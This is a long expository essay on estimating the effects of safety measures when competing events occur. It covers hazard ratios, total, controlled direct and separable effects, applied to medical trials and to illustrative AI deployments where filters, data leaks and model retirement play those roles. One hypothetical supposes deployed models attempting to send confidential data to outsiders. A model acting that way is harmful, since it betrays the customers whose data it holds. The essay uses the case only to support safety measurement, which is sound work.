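The disagreement is largely about what a causal effect has to compare. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) argues that it must compare the same individuals under two treatments, and the survivors at time 5 are different people depending on the treatment. For the defenders, comparing two summaries of the same starting population is enough. They read the ratio of 0.70 at time 5 to mean that the death rate among the survivors would be 30% lower if everyone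 were treated than if no one were. That reading is correct, but most readers would wrongly take the ratio to mean that treatment lowers the death rate by 30% in the people who have lived that long.

The hazard ratio is easier to defend when only one kind of event is possible. If a treatment has no effect on anyone, both groups lose the same kinds of people at the same rate, and the ratio stays at 1. The groups can diverge only after the treatment has changed when someone has the event. Apart from sampling error, a ratio other than 1 therefore shows that the treatment affects the event in some way, even if the size and timing of the effect are hard to interpret.

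### How large is the distortion?

Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, suspected that critics had exaggerated the problem. They simulated trials of a treatment that doubles the hazard, gave half the participants a hidden risk factor, and left that factor out of the Cox model. When the factor multiplied the hazard by five, the estimated log hazard ratio was about 18% too small, giving a hazard ratio of 1.77 instead of 2. A tenfold factor reduced the ratio to about 1.53. The distortion was smaller when the factor was rare or when few participants had the event. If fewer than 15% had the event, even a tenfold factor changed the log hazard ratio for any single year by no more than 18%.

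They also simulated Hernán's hormone trial with the same numbers of women and heart disease events. The true hazard ratio was 1.81 throughout, and a hidden factor multiplied the hazard by 25. Only one of 6,000 simulated trials gave an overall ratio as low as the real trial's 1.24, and none gave a ratio as low as 0.70 in the last period. Other kinds of hidden factor came somewhat closer to the real results, but only under extreme assumptions.

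The ratio may have fallen partly because 42% of the women assigned to hormones stopped taking them. This can't explain the whole decline, since the overall ratio among women who kept taking the hormones was 1.50, still below 1.81. Abrahamowicz and colleagues think the effect of the hormones probably did change with time. The late ratio of 0.70 was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.14. Hernán's example is therefore weaker evidence of selection than its fame suggests, although his general argument doesn't depend on it.

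In a response to these simulations, Dumas and Stensrud accept that the hazard ratio is close to the risk ratio when events are rare, but say there is no general threshold for "rare". They construct two imaginary breast cancer trials. In the first, the therapy halves the hazard for half the patients and does nothing for the other half, who have more aggressive tumours. In the second, it halves the hazard for everyone, but some patients have three times the hazard of others. When the five-year risk is 10% in each subgroup, the hazard ratio is within 2% of the risk ratio in the first trial but not in the second.

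Their trials also show that the overall ratio can be misleading even before any selection. In the trial with aggressive tumours, the hazard ratios in the two halves are 0.5 and 1, which average 0.75, but the overall ratio is already 0.83 in the first year because the patients whom the therapy doesn't help have most of the events. Statisticians call the hazard ratio non-collapsible because the overall value need not be an average of the subgroup values. It can even fall outside their range, as the 0.73 in the genetic example does.

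For trials with one kind of event, Abrahamowicz and colleagues make the stronger argument about size, because hidden factors that multiply a hazard by ten are unusual in medicine and many trials record few events. It is less clear that such factors are unusual among AI deployments, where one customer may have the model answer questions about opening hours and another may let it search patient files.

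### Does the defence carry over to retirement?

The formal part of the argument still holds when there are two kinds of event. The cause-specific hazard of harm at time t is the rate at which the original deployments have their first harm at that time, divided by the share of them still in the risk set. Both quantities can be calculated from the distribution of when and how deployments would leave the risk set. There is one such distribution if all deployments had the measure and another if none did, so the hazard ratio is still a contrast between functionals of these two distributions.

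The 0.50 in the selective-retirement example is therefore a population causal effect. Giving every deployment the filter would halve the rate of first leaks among those still at risk in month 6, but the definition doesn't require the filter to prevent any leaks. A ratio other than 1 also no longer shows an effect on the event, because retirement alone can make the groups differ.

The harm hazard also no longer determines the risk. In Case B it was the same in both groups, yet the 12-month risk still halved. *Causal Inference for First Non‐Fatal Events With the Competing Risk of Death* accordingly treats the Cox hazard ratio as a causal estimand only if there are no deaths and the model is correct.

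Calculating a net risk from the harm hazards, as the Kaplan–Meier estimator does when it treats retirements as dropouts, does not solve this problem when retirement is selective. In the selective-retirement example, the true net 12-month risk is 36.5% in both groups. The calculation gives 36.5% without the filter but only 23.4% with it, because the deployments that left were mainly the risky ones.

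Selection can distort the hazard ratio even when harms such as leaks are very rare. In the simulations by Abrahamowicz and colleagues, participants left the risk set only by having the event or reaching the end of the trial, so rare events meant little selection. But deployments also leave the risk set when they are retired, which is common even when harm is rare. If both harm hazards in the example were a hundred times smaller, 0.0008 and 0.0001, the ratio at month 6 would still be 0.51.

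The ratio also depends on the length of the trial. Estimated from first leaks per month at risk, it is 0.87 after three months of selective retirement and 0.67 after twelve. The Cox model also averages a changing ratio over time. Gorfine and Nevo (2026), in *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, a comment on the paper by Beyersmann and colleagues, explain that the weights in this average depend on how long researchers follow participants and on who drops out. Two trials can therefore produce different ratios even if the treatment works identically in both.

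Beyersmann and colleagues still see a use for hazards in explaining why risks change. They discuss trials in which two cancer drugs, vandetanib and abiraterone, roughly halved the hazard of progression or death. More patients had adverse events on these drugs than in the control groups, and the manufacturers counted this against the drugs. But the hazard ratios for adverse events showed no statistically significant increase. A plausible explanation is that patients on the drugs did well for longer, so they stayed on treatment longer and had more time to have an adverse event, much as the filtered deployments in Case A had more time to leak.

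Beyersmann and colleagues propose to describe a drug as effective and comparatively safe if it lowers the hazard of the disease outcome and doesn't change the hazard of adverse events. Selective retirement suggests that an unchanged hazard of adverse events is reassuring only if the drug hasn't altered the mix of patients who remain, a condition they don't include. A toxic drug that drove the frailest patients off treatment early could leave that hazard looking unchanged.

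One way to restore a like-for-like comparison is to compare only deployments that would still be in the risk set at month 6 both with and without the filter. Beyersmann and colleagues describe a version of this for patients who would survive under either treatment. In the selective-retirement example, it would give the correct ratio of 1. But nobody can identify these deployments, because the provider sees each one only with the filter or only without it.

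### When the ratio points the wrong way

The misleading ratio discussed so far came from a filter that had no effect on harm. The cause-specific hazard ratio can be below 1 even when a measure makes harm come sooner, as Lo, Wilke and Emura (2025) show in *On the implications of proportional hazards assumptions for competing risks modelling*.

In Lo and colleagues' model, each deployment has a time when it would first cause harm if it never retired, and a time when it would retire if it never caused harm. Only the earlier event happens. The two times may be related, because customers who are close to a leak may also be close to leaving. The model represents this relationship with a Gumbel copula, a formula whose parameter θ is 1 when the times are unrelated and grows as they become more closely linked.

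If the first of these times has a constant marginal hazard a and the second a constant marginal hazard b, the cause-specific hazard of harm works out as

a^θ × (a^θ + b^θ)^(1/θ − 1)

The cause-specific hazard of harm is a when θ is 1, and a²/√(a² + b²) when θ is 2, a moderately strong link. When θ is 2, faster retirement (a larger b) therefore lowers this hazard even if a stays the same.

If a = 0.04 and b = 0.10 without the filter, the cause-specific hazard is 0.0149. A badly designed filter might make leaks more likely, raising a to 0.05, and also annoy customers, raising b to 0.30. The cause-specific hazard would then fall to 0.0082, because most of the deployments that were about to leak would retire just before they did. The hazard ratio would be 0.55, even though the 12-month net risk would rise from 38.1% to 45.1%.

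Lo and colleagues find that such a reversal is more likely when the measure speeds up retirement more than harm, retirement is already much more common than harm, and the times to retirement and harm are strongly linked. An intrusive filter on a model that rarely leaks could easily meet the first two conditions, but the third is harder to judge. The reversal can't happen in this statistical model if the two times are unrelated, so the result shows that a reversal is possible but doesn't suggest that most hazard ratios point the wrong way.

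More data from the same trial wouldn't settle the matter, because the harms and retirements in this example would look exactly the same if the two times were unrelated and the filter had cut the marginal hazard of harm from 0.0149 to 0.0082.

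## What do the total effect and the controlled direct effect each tell us?

Comparing risks instead of hazards avoids the selection problem, because every deployment stays in the denominator. But the analyst must still decide how to treat deployments that retired without causing harm. Counting them as deployments without harm gives the total effect of a safety measure. Asking whether they would have caused harm had they stayed in service gives the controlled direct effect. In Case A, where the filter halves the hazard of harm and prolongs service, the total effect over 36 months is an increase of 7.3 percentage points in the risk of harm, and the controlled direct effect is a decrease of 25.0 points.

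### The two definitions

Young and colleagues write Yₖ₊₁^a for the outcome a deployment would have by month k + 1 if its treatment were a, with 1 again standing for harm. The total effect is

Pr[Yₖ₊₁^(a=1) = 1] − Pr[Yₖ₊₁^(a=0) = 1]

The total effect is the share of deployments that would cause harm by the horizon if all of them had the measure, minus the share if none had it. In each scenario, customers and the provider retire the model when they naturally would. A filter can therefore change the total effect by stopping leaks or by changing how long customers stay.

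For the controlled direct effect, Young and colleagues add a second condition, d̄ = 0, which stands for an intervention that prevents the competing event throughout follow-up:

Pr[Yₖ₊₁^(a=1, d̄=0) = 1] − Pr[Yₖ₊₁^(a=0, d̄=0) = 1]

Both terms are net risks. The effect is "controlled" because the imagined intervention prevents retirement in both groups, and "direct" because the measure can then no longer affect harm through retirement.

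*Causal treatment effect decompositions with time-to-event outcomes under competing events* (Valtanen, Härkänen and colleagues, 2026) connects the two effects by describing the cumulative risk as the part of the net risk that the competing event doesn't intercept. In Case A without the filter, the 36-month net risk is 76.3%, and retirement intercepts 47.9 points of it, leaving a cumulative risk of 28.4%. With the filter, the net risk is 51.3%, but retirement intercepts only 15.7 points because customers stay so long, leaving 35.6%. The filter therefore lowers the net risk by 25.0 points but reduces the amount that retirement intercepts by 32.2 points. The difference, apart from rounding, is the total effect, a 7.3-point increase in cumulative risk.

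### When retirement counts as censoring

Young and colleagues count a competing event as a censoring event only if the question supposes that somebody prevented it. Retirement is therefore a censoring event for the controlled direct effect but not for the total effect.

The rule also covers other events, such as a customer switching the filter off in month 5. To estimate the effect of assigning the filter, the provider keeps the deployment in the analysis and counts any later leak. To estimate what would happen if every customer kept the filter on, the provider treats switching it off as a censoring event.

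Beyersmann and colleagues note that an analyst who only wants to estimate a cause-specific hazard may code retirements as censored in the software, because the calculation only requires knowing which deployments are still in the risk set. This coding doesn't assume that anyone prevented retirement, and the resulting hazard doesn't describe what would happen without retirement.

The net risks of different events can't be added together, because each is calculated as if the others had been prevented. Beuscart, Pagniez and colleagues (2012), in *Overestimation of the probability of death on peritoneal dialysis*, followed 383 kidney patients who could die, switch to another form of dialysis or receive a transplant. When they estimated the five-year probability of each event by censoring the other two, they got 50%, 59% and 39%. With the 12% of patients who remained on peritoneal dialysis, the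 total is 160%.

### The effects in the three cases

The table gives the effects at 36 months in percentage points. The retirement column counts only deployments that retire before any harm, so the first two columns add up to the third, apart from rounding. The numbers are illustrative, and the last column rests on the assumption that retired deployments would have caused harm at the same rate as those that stayed.

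| | Total effect on harm | Effect on retirement | Effect on harm or retirement | Controlled direct effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: the measure prolongs service | +7.3 | −26.4 | −19.1 | −25.0 |
| Case B: the measure only hastens retirement | −16.6 | +17.3 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Case C: the measure leaves retirement alone | −11.9 | +11.3 | −0.7 | −25.0 |

The direct effect is the same in Cases A and C because the net risk depends only on the hazard of harm, which the filter halves in both. In Case B the direct effect is zero, which is correct because the filter does not stop leaks there.

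In Case C the filter doesn't affect the hazard of retirement, so none of the total effect comes from changing when customers retire the model. The total effect is still less than half the controlled direct effect, which counts the leaks the filter would prevent if no customer retired the model. Many of those leaks wouldn't happen even without the filter, because the customer would retire the model first.

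The third column treats harm and retirement as a single event, called a composite outcome. Medical trials often use composites such as "heart attack or death", partly because they leave no competing event. In Case A, more deployments leak, but the composite still falls by 19.1 points because fewer are retired, and this fall could be mistaken for a success. Death from any cause is a bad outcome for a patient, but few people would consider a customer's routine upgrade comparable to a leak of confidential data. Even in medicine, a composite can hide a lot, because effects in opposite directions partly cancel.

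The size of the direct effect also depends on the horizon. It is −16.8 points at 12 months, is largest at about 35 months and shrinks to −8.2 points after ten years. It shrinks because, if nobody ever retired a model, nearly every deployment in the example would eventually leak, with or without the filter. A filter that works well throughout can therefore have a small direct effect at a very distant horizon.

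Rojas-Saunero, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Questions Before Methods in Dementia Research With Competing Events*, found the pattern of Case A in people. They compared 2,607 former smokers with 1,572 current smokers, aged 55 to 70 at the start of a long-running Rotterdam study. They estimated that quitting lowered the 20-year risk of death by 17.4 percentage points. Its total effect on the risk of dementia was an increase of 2.1 points (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 4.2), while the controlled direct effect, with death prevented, was a decrease of 2.7 points (−6.1 to 0.8 for the change in risk). Both dementia intervals include zero and the study was observational, so the opposite signs could be due to chance or to other differences between the groups. But quitting could plausibly protect the brain and still lead to more dementia, because people who quit live longer and have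 more time to develop it.

### A drug that prevents cancer by killing the patient

Young and colleagues use an extreme example to show how a total effect can mislead. Suppose every patient given estrogen would immediately die of cardiovascular disease, while patients on placebo could die only of prostate cancer. No treated patient would then die of prostate cancer, so the total effect of estrogen on prostate cancer death would be protective. That result would be correct, but it would not be a reason to prescribe estrogen, because the drug would prevent prostate cancer deaths only by killing patients first.

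A filter that blocks every request would have the same kind of success as in Case B, but in a more extreme form. All the customers would cancel in the first week, and none would have a leak.

Young and colleagues suggest also estimating the effect on the competing event, which would expose the problem in all these examples. Researchers often omit this estimate. Rojas-Saunero and colleagues reviewed studies of the causes of dementia and found that most did not explicitly report even how many participants had died.

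How much the problem matters depends on the competing event. Young and colleagues compare deaths with hospital discharges in a study of infections caught in hospital. If a treatment prevents infections only by getting patients home sooner, a doctor may not mind. Model retirement can resemble either event. Customers lose something if they leave because the filter ruined a useful product, but they gain if they move to a safer model. The total effect on the old model's leaks doesn't distinguish between these cases.

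### What each effect needs from the data

In a randomised trial without loss to follow-up, the provider can estimate the total effect by calculating the proportion of deployments assigned to each group that had a leak, then subtracting one proportion from the other. Random assignment of the filter justifies the comparison, so the provider doesn't need to know why anyone retired the model. It has to make assumptions only if it loses track of some customers, for example because they switch off their logs.

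The controlled direct effect is harder to estimate than the total effect because the analyst has to work out what the retired deployments would have done if they had stayed in use. Randomly assigning the filter doesn't help with this.

First, among deployments with the same recorded history, those that retire in a given month must have the same prospects of harm as those that stay. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. It holds if the provider has measured and adjusted for every common cause of retirement and harm. An unmeasured cause of harm doesn't violate it unless that cause also affects retirement. In the selective-retirement example, the sensitivity of customers' data was a common cause, and leaving it out made a direct effect of zero look like a benefit.

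In every group the analyst distinguishes, some deployments must also stay in service, because they represent the ones that left. This condition is called positivity. If every hospital retires the model by month 6, the trial contains no information about leaks at hospitals in month 7.

Finally, the net risk has no definite value unless there is a well-defined way to prevent retirement. Statisticians discuss this requirement under the name "consistency". For example, "if nobody had died of heart disease" could refer to a new drug, better surgery or a different diet, each of which might also change the risk of dying of cancer.

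Censoring people at the competing event can give the wrong answer about a world without that event, even when such a world is realistic. Beuscart and colleagues tested this with kidney transplants, which are rare in some countries. They simulated two dialysis centres whose patients had identical survival times on dialysis, and made transplants available at only one of them. If censoring patients at transplantation correctly estimated the risk of death without transplants, the estimate would have been the same at both centres. It was higher at the centre with transplants, because the patients who received them were younger and healthier than those who remained on dialysis. As the share of patients on the waiting list rose from 5% to 50%, the gap at ten years grew from 1.5 to 18 percentage points.

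### When warning signs cause the retirement

Transplants removed the patients with the best prospects. The AI deployments most likely to cause harm, however, may be retired first, because customers and providers react to signs of trouble.

Suppose 1,000 deployments run for three months without a leak, but in 200 of them the model has tried to send confidential data to an outsider and failed only by luck. If all 1,000 stayed in service for the rest of the year, half of the 200 with these near misses would leak, compared with 5% of the other 800. At the end of the third month, customers worried by a near miss retire 180 of the 200 deployments. Other customers retire 10% of theirs for ordinary reasons. These numbers are again illustrative.

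| | Near miss | No near miss | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments at month 3 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Leaks by month 12 if all stayed | 100 | 40 | 140 (14%) |
| Retired at month 3 | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Leaks by month 12 among those that stayed | 10 of 20 | 36 of 720 | 46 of 740 (6.2%) |

The net risk is 14%. An analyst who simply censors the retired deployments would put it at 6.2%, less than half the true figure.

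If the provider recorded the near misses, it can correct the estimate by inverse probability weighting, which weights each remaining deployment by 1 divided by its probability of staying. A tenth of the deployments with a near miss stayed, so each one that stayed counts as ten. Each remaining deployment without a near miss counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The weighted number of leaks is 10 × 10 + 36 × 1.11, or about 140, which gives the correct 14%.

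This weighting works only because 20 of the 200 nervous customers kept the model. If only two had kept it, each would stand for 100 deployments, and the estimated net risk would be 4%, 14% or 24% depending on whether none, one or both of them had a leak. If all 200 had left, we couldn't estimate the net risk this way at all. The more thoroughly customers and providers remove dangerous deployments, the less we can learn about the net risk from their data.

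In *Illustrating Implications of Misaligned Causal Questions and Statistics*, Kawahara, McGrath and Young (2026) simulated trials in which nearly everyone in some subgroup had the competing event. The variance of the estimated direct effect was about 11 to 62 times as large as in simulations without such a subgroup, even though each simulated trial had 100,000 participants.

The same example shows that a safety measure can reduce harm even when its controlled direct effect is zero. Suppose the measure is a monitor that alerts customers to near misses they would otherwise not notice. Without it, customers retire 10% of all deployments, regardless of their risk of a leak. The remaining 900 deployments have 126 leaks, so the cumulative risk is 12.6%, compared with 4.6% when the monitor is on. The total effect is −8.0 percentage points. The controlled direct effect is zero because the monitor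 doesn't stop leaks at deployments that stay in service.

The monitor did what its designers wanted. Valtanen and colleagues make a similar point about hospital infections, that if an intervention aims to send patients home sooner, its effect through discharge is intended. Case B showed the same pattern of less harm, more retirement and no direct effect, but its filter drove customers away regardless of their risk. To tell a useful monitor from an annoying filter, the provider has to look at which deployments were retired. With the monitor, 180 of the 260 retirements followed a near miss.

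An analyst who censored the retirements without using the near misses would estimate net risks of 6.2% with the monitor and 14% without it, and would wrongly conclude that the monitor has a direct effect of −7.8 percentage points.

### The estrogen trial again

Young and colleagues estimated both effects in the prostate cancer trial. In each group, 89 patients died from all causes combined, so any effect on prostate cancer deaths could have come from patients dying of something else first.

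They used the g-formula, which calculates the risks from statistical models of the monthly hazards, and a second method, which weights the patients who remain in follow-up. The table shows the risk ratios at 60 months, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Effect of estrogen | g-formula | Weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect on prostate cancer death | 0.76 (0.47 to 1.24) | 0.78 (0.49 to 1.28) |
| Total effect on death from other causes | 1.28 (0.97 to 1.61) | 1.19 (0.91 to 1.54) |
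| Controlled direct effect on prostate cancer death | 0.91 (0.57 to 1.47) | 0.98 (0.56 to 1.59) |

With other deaths prevented, the estimated reduction in prostate cancer deaths shrinks from about a quarter to a tenth or less. This fits the suspicion that some patients avoided dying of prostate cancer because estrogen killed them in another way first. But every interval includes 1, and the intervals for the total and direct effects overlap almost completely. In percentage points, the g-formula estimate of the direct effect is −3, with an interval from −19 to +14. We therefore can't tell from this trial whether estrogen directly prevents prostate cancer deaths.

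Estimating the direct effect also requires much stronger assumptions than estimating the total effect. Nobody left the study before month 50, so simple proportions are enough to estimate the total effect up to then. Estimating the direct effect requires assuming that four characteristics recorded at the start (age, daily activity, haemoglobin level and history of cardiovascular disease) captured every common cause of the two kinds of death. A patient whose general health collapsed in the second year would have been more likely to die of either, but the data don't record such changes.

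Later analyses of the same patients show that the results depend heavily on the model. Valtanen and colleagues let the effect of estrogen vary more flexibly over time and estimated that its direct effect was a reduction of about 8 points at 36 months and 5 points at the end. They concluded that other deaths explained very little of the apparent benefit, whereas Young and colleagues had thought that other deaths might explain it. With only 61 prostate cancer deaths and wide intervals, the data are compatible with both readings.

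Kawahara and colleagues also reanalysed the trial. The largest weight in their estimate of the direct effect was 14.4, so at one point in follow-up a single patient counted as more than 14 patients.

### Can a provider prevent retirement?

Many statisticians doubt that the controlled direct effect is useful in medicine. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* that it is often of no practical interest when the competing event is death, because nobody can prevent death.

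This objection is much weaker for AI models. A provider sets the shutdown date and can postpone it, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Before promising three years of support instead of one, the provider would want to know how many leaks to expect over the longer period and how many of them the filter would prevent. It can't estimate that from the cumulative risk in a trial where most customers left within a year, but it might be able to from a net risk. The net risk also seems relevant to a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, the files needed to run it, because the developer can't withdraw them once other people have copies.

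However, users can still switch to something else even if a provider keeps a model available or releases its weights openly. Neither policy reduces retirement to zero, so the direct effect of −25.0 points in Case A is a limit that a real policy would not reach.

An analyst can instead calculate the measure's effect at a realistic rate of retirement. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026), a paper on vaccines, defines controlled effects, with the hazards of competing events set to chosen levels. Suppose a promise of long-term support would lower the monthly retirement hazard to 0.025 in both groups of the running example. The 36-month risk of harm would then be 55.6% without the filter and 35.6% with it, an effect of −20.0 points. If the retirement hazard stayed at 0.10 in both groups, the effect would be −11.9 points, as in Case C. The filter prevents more leaks when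 customers stay longer. The provider can choose the retirement rate that matches its plans. These calculations still assume that the deployments a new policy would retain are as likely to leak as the ones that stay today.

Safety retirements limit the argument further, because no responsible provider would promise to keep a model in service whatever happened. Hernán and colleagues object to assuming in medical studies that patients continue a treatment despite serious adverse events, since no doctor would follow such a plan. They recommend describing a realistic strategy in full, including the valid reasons to stop. A trial participant who quits because of serious side effects has then followed the strategy, unlike one who quits because he dislikes his doctor.

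For a model, the strategy could be to retire a deployment immediately after a near miss and otherwise keep it in service for a year. Ordinary retirements would then be censoring events, because we suppose that the provider prevented them, while safety retirements would remain competing events. In the near-miss example, the 12-month risk under this strategy is 4%, because only the 40 leaks at deployments without a near miss would happen. The provider can estimate this risk even if every nervous customer leaves, since it no longer has to guess what would have happened if those deployments had stayed in service.

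A scheduled shutdown ends all the remaining deployments on a platform, whether or not they were about to leak. Exchangeability is therefore much more plausible than it is for death or for a customer's decision to leave, unless the provider chose the date because of safety concerns. But positivity fails because no deployments remain after the shutdown. If everyone joined the trial on the same day and the provider shut the model down after 16 months, any estimate of the 36-month net risk would have to extrapolate from those 16 months. When customers decide for themselves, positivity usually holds because some of them stay, but exchangeability may fail because they differ from those who leave in ways that nobody recorded.

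The net risk without retirement can also depend on how the provider keeps a model in service. The provider could keep fixing security flaws or only leave the servers running, and it could retain customers with a discount or with a contract that is expensive to break. A customer who stays only for the discount may send few requests, which leaves little opportunity for a leak. A model that stays in service for three years may also face attacks that nobody had invented during the trial. The provider therefore has to say which version of "no retirement" it means.

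The provider can test the policy, though, by offering extended service to a random half of the customers in each group of the filter trial. A medical researcher can't do the equivalent, which would be randomly assigning patients not to die of heart disease. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered customers who received the offer would give the effect of the filter under that policy. The provider wouldn't need to know every common cause of retirement and harm, because it would be counting actual leaks instead of estimating the ones that retirement prevented.

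## What if the safety measure changes when the model is retired?

In Case A, the total effect of +7.3 percentage points combines the lower hazard of a leak with the longer service. The controlled direct effect of −25.0 points leaves out the longer service, but it is calculated as if no customer ever retired the model. Neither number measures how many leaks the filter would prevent if customers retired the model exactly as they do without the filter.

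Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Separable effects for causal inference in the presence of competing events*, pose that question by imagining a treatment split into two parts, one that acts on the event of interest and one that acts on the competing event, and then giving people one part without the other.

### Splitting the filter

Suppose the filter in Case A comes with a security certificate, and customers stay longer only because the certificate satisfies their compliance departments. Let A_Y be the filter's blocking of dangerous output and A_D the certificate. In the trial, every deployment gets both or neither, so A_Y and A_D always equal A. A later trial could assign them separately, creating four groups. The table gives the 36-month risk of a leak in each group, calculated from the illustrative hazards of Case A.

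| | No certificate (a_D = 0) | Certificate (a_D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No blocking (a_Y = 0) | 28.4% | 55.6% |
| Blocking (a_Y = 1) | 16.4% | 35.6% |

The separable direct effect is the effect of the blocking with the certificate held fixed:

Pr[Yₖ₊₁^(a_Y=1, a_D) = 1] − Pr[Yₖ₊₁^(a_Y=0, a_D) = 1]

The separable indirect effect is the effect of the certificate with the blocking held fixed:

Pr[Yₖ₊₁^(a_Y, a_D=1) = 1] − Pr[Yₖ₊₁^(a_Y, a_D=0) = 1]

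Without the certificate, blocking lowers the risk by 11.9 percentage points (the table's percentages are rounded). Adding the certificate to the blocking then raises the risk by 19.2 points, because customers stay longer. The total effect is an increase of 7.3 points.

The total is the same if the certificate is counted first, but the parts are different. The certificate alone raises the risk by 27.2 points, and blocking then lowers it by 20.0. Blocking has a larger effect in this order because customers stay longer, which leaves more leaks to prevent. The relevant figure is −11.9 for a provider that could run the filter without telling anyone, and −20.0 for one that has already promised the certificate and is deciding whether the blocking is worth its cost.

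In the prostate cancer trial, estrogen is thought to slow the cancer by suppressing testosterone and to cause cardiovascular deaths by promoting blood clotting. Real treatments resemble each of these two parts of estrogen therapy. Stensrud and colleagues point out that castration and some newer drugs also stop testosterone production but don't raise cardiovascular risk. A pill combining estrogen with testosterone would roughly preserve the cardiovascular harm while cancelling the benefit.

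Other treatments are much harder to split. Statins may protect against both dementia and death by lowering cholesterol. To separate these effects, Stensrud and colleagues had to imagine a surgical implant that carries cholesterol past the small vessels of the brain. They warn that such a convoluted split makes the necessary assumptions hard to judge.

Some AI safety measures may be more like statins than estrogen. Further training can make a model both less likely to reveal data and less useful, and the provider may not be able to remove either effect separately. Valtanen and colleagues object that requiring a feasible split is too restrictive for treatments such as lifestyle programmes, which inevitably affect both events. Their own method needs no split. They consider a hypothetical deployment in which leaks occur as they would with the filter and retirement occurs as it would without it.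 Their natural direct effect uses the same estimation formula as the separable direct effect, so it is also −11.9 points in Case A. A later trial could check that figure only if the provider can split the filter, because no experiment could otherwise produce this combination.

### When is the direct effect really direct?

The figure of −11.9 separates the effect of the blocking from that of retirement only if two conditions hold. The filter's blocking must affect retirement only by preventing leaks, and its certificate must affect leaks only by changing when customers retire the model. Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues (2020) call this full isolation in *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings*.

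The certificate would violate this requirement if reassured customers also gave the model access to more sensitive files. It would then cause leaks both through that access and by prolonging service, and the indirect effect of +19.2 points would include both. The effect of the blocking would still be direct. Stensrud and colleagues give the example of intensive blood pressure treatment, which may injure the kidneys and may also keep patients alive long enough to have a kidney injury. Even if one part of the treatment acts only on the kidneys, the rest lowers blood pressure, which affects both the kidneys and survival.

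The blocking would violate this assumption if it prevented near misses that would have frightened customers into leaving. Customers would then stay longer because of the blocking itself, and the supposed direct effect would include leaks during the extra months. Filters seem especially prone to this problem, because near misses are an obvious reason to retire a model.

When isolation fails, the separable effects still describe what would happen if the provider shipped one part of the filter without the other, but they no longer divide the total effect neatly into a part that acts through retirement and a part that does not.

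### Estimating the missing groups

The original trial contains only two of the four groups. To calculate the risk with blocking but no certificate, the analyst takes the hazard of a leak from the filtered group and the hazard of retirement from the unfiltered group. Let h(s | a, l) be the probability of a first leak in month s among deployments still at risk, in group a and with characteristics l recorded at the start. Let r(s | a, l) be the same probability for retirement. The risk by month K is

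Σₗ Pr(L = l) × Σₛ₌₁ᴷ h(s | a_Y, l) × Πⱼ₌₁ˢ [1 − r(j | a_D, l)] × Πⱼ₌₁ˢ⁻¹ [1 − h(j | a_Y, l)]

The products give the probability that a deployment reaches month s without retiring or leaking. Multiplying by h(s | a_Y, l) gives the probability that its first leak comes in that month. The sums then add up the months and average over the kinds of customer. In Case A, where the hazards are constant and all deployments in a group are alike, the continuous-time version reduces to

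0.02/(0.02 + 0.10) × [1 − exp(−0.12 × 36)] = 16.4%

The analyst can also reweight the leaks in the filtered group. At the filtered group's retirement hazard, 74% of deployments would avoid retirement for 12 months, compared with 30% at the unfiltered group's hazard. A leak at a filtered deployment in month 12 therefore counts as 0.30/0.74, or about 0.41, of a leak.

Both methods rely on two assumptions, which Stensrud and colleagues call the dismissible component conditions. Among deployments with the same recorded characteristics, the certificate must not affect the hazard of a leak, and the blocking must not affect the hazard of retirement. A trial of the whole filter can't test these conditions, but a four-group trial could.

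The conditions fail if something unrecorded causes both leaks and retirement, even if the two parts of the filter are perfectly isolated. In the selective-retirement example, the true direct effect is zero, but an analyst who hadn't recorded which customers had sensitive data would estimate a 12-month separable direct effect of −9.4 points.

These calculations also assume the provider assigns the filter once, but a customer may switch it off after a few months, just as a patient may stop taking a drug. *Encoding and inference on separable effects for sustained treatments* (2025) extends the method to treatments that continue over time and applies it to kidney injury in SPRINT, a blood pressure trial.

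### Why is it smaller than the controlled direct effect?

The table compares the effects at 36 months, in percentage points. For the separable direct effect, models are retired as they would be without the measure.

| | Separable direct effect | Separable indirect effect | Total effect | Controlled direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: the measure prolongs service | −11.9 | +19.2 | +7.3 | −25.0 |
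| Case B: the measure only hastens retirement | 0 | −16.6 | −16.6 | 0 |
| Case C: the measure leaves retirement alone | −11.9 | 0 | −11.9 | −25.0 |

In Case A, retirement at the unfiltered rate intercepts 47.9 points of the 76.3% net risk without the filter, but only 34.9 points of the 51.3% net risk with it. The 13.0-point difference consists of leaks that retirement would have preempted even without the filter. Valtanen and colleagues call this the reference interception. It doesn't depend on whether the filter changes when models are retired, so the two direct effects differ by the same amount in Case C.

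The separable direct effect also requires less of the data. If every hospital without the filter retires the model by month 6, positivity fails for the controlled direct effect. The separable direct effect with a_D = 0 doesn't depend on what those hospitals would have done later, because under that retirement pattern none of them would still be using the model.

### Answering the wrong question

Many analysts want to know what a treatment does apart from its effect on competing events, and they simply censor people when those events occur. Kawahara and colleagues examined what goes wrong if the analyst really wanted a separable direct effect. They distinguish three sources of error:

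- Estimand error is the difference between the effect the analyst wanted and the effect the method is designed to estimate. In Case A, it is the gap between −11.9 and −25.0 points.
- Non-identification error comes from failed causal assumptions, such as an unmeasured cause of both events. More data don't remove it.
- Statistical error is the remaining bias and variance of the estimate.

Kawahara and colleagues measured estimand error by calculating both direct effects for many combinations of causes and effect sizes. When competing events were common, the two effects often differed substantially, and in some scenarios they had opposite signs, although both were then close to zero. The differences were negligible when competing events were rare in every group.

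The signs can differ if a measure helps some customers and harms others. Suppose half the deployments are at hospitals, where a filter lowers the net risk from 40% to 30%. The other half are at small shops, where a poorly protected log of blocked text raises it from 10% to 16%. The average effect without retirement is −2 points. But if 80% of hospitals and 10% of shops retire the model before anything can leak, with or without the filter, the average effect is ½ × (0.2 × −10 + 0.9 × 6), or +1.7 points. Retirement removes most of the customers whom the filter would have helped. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

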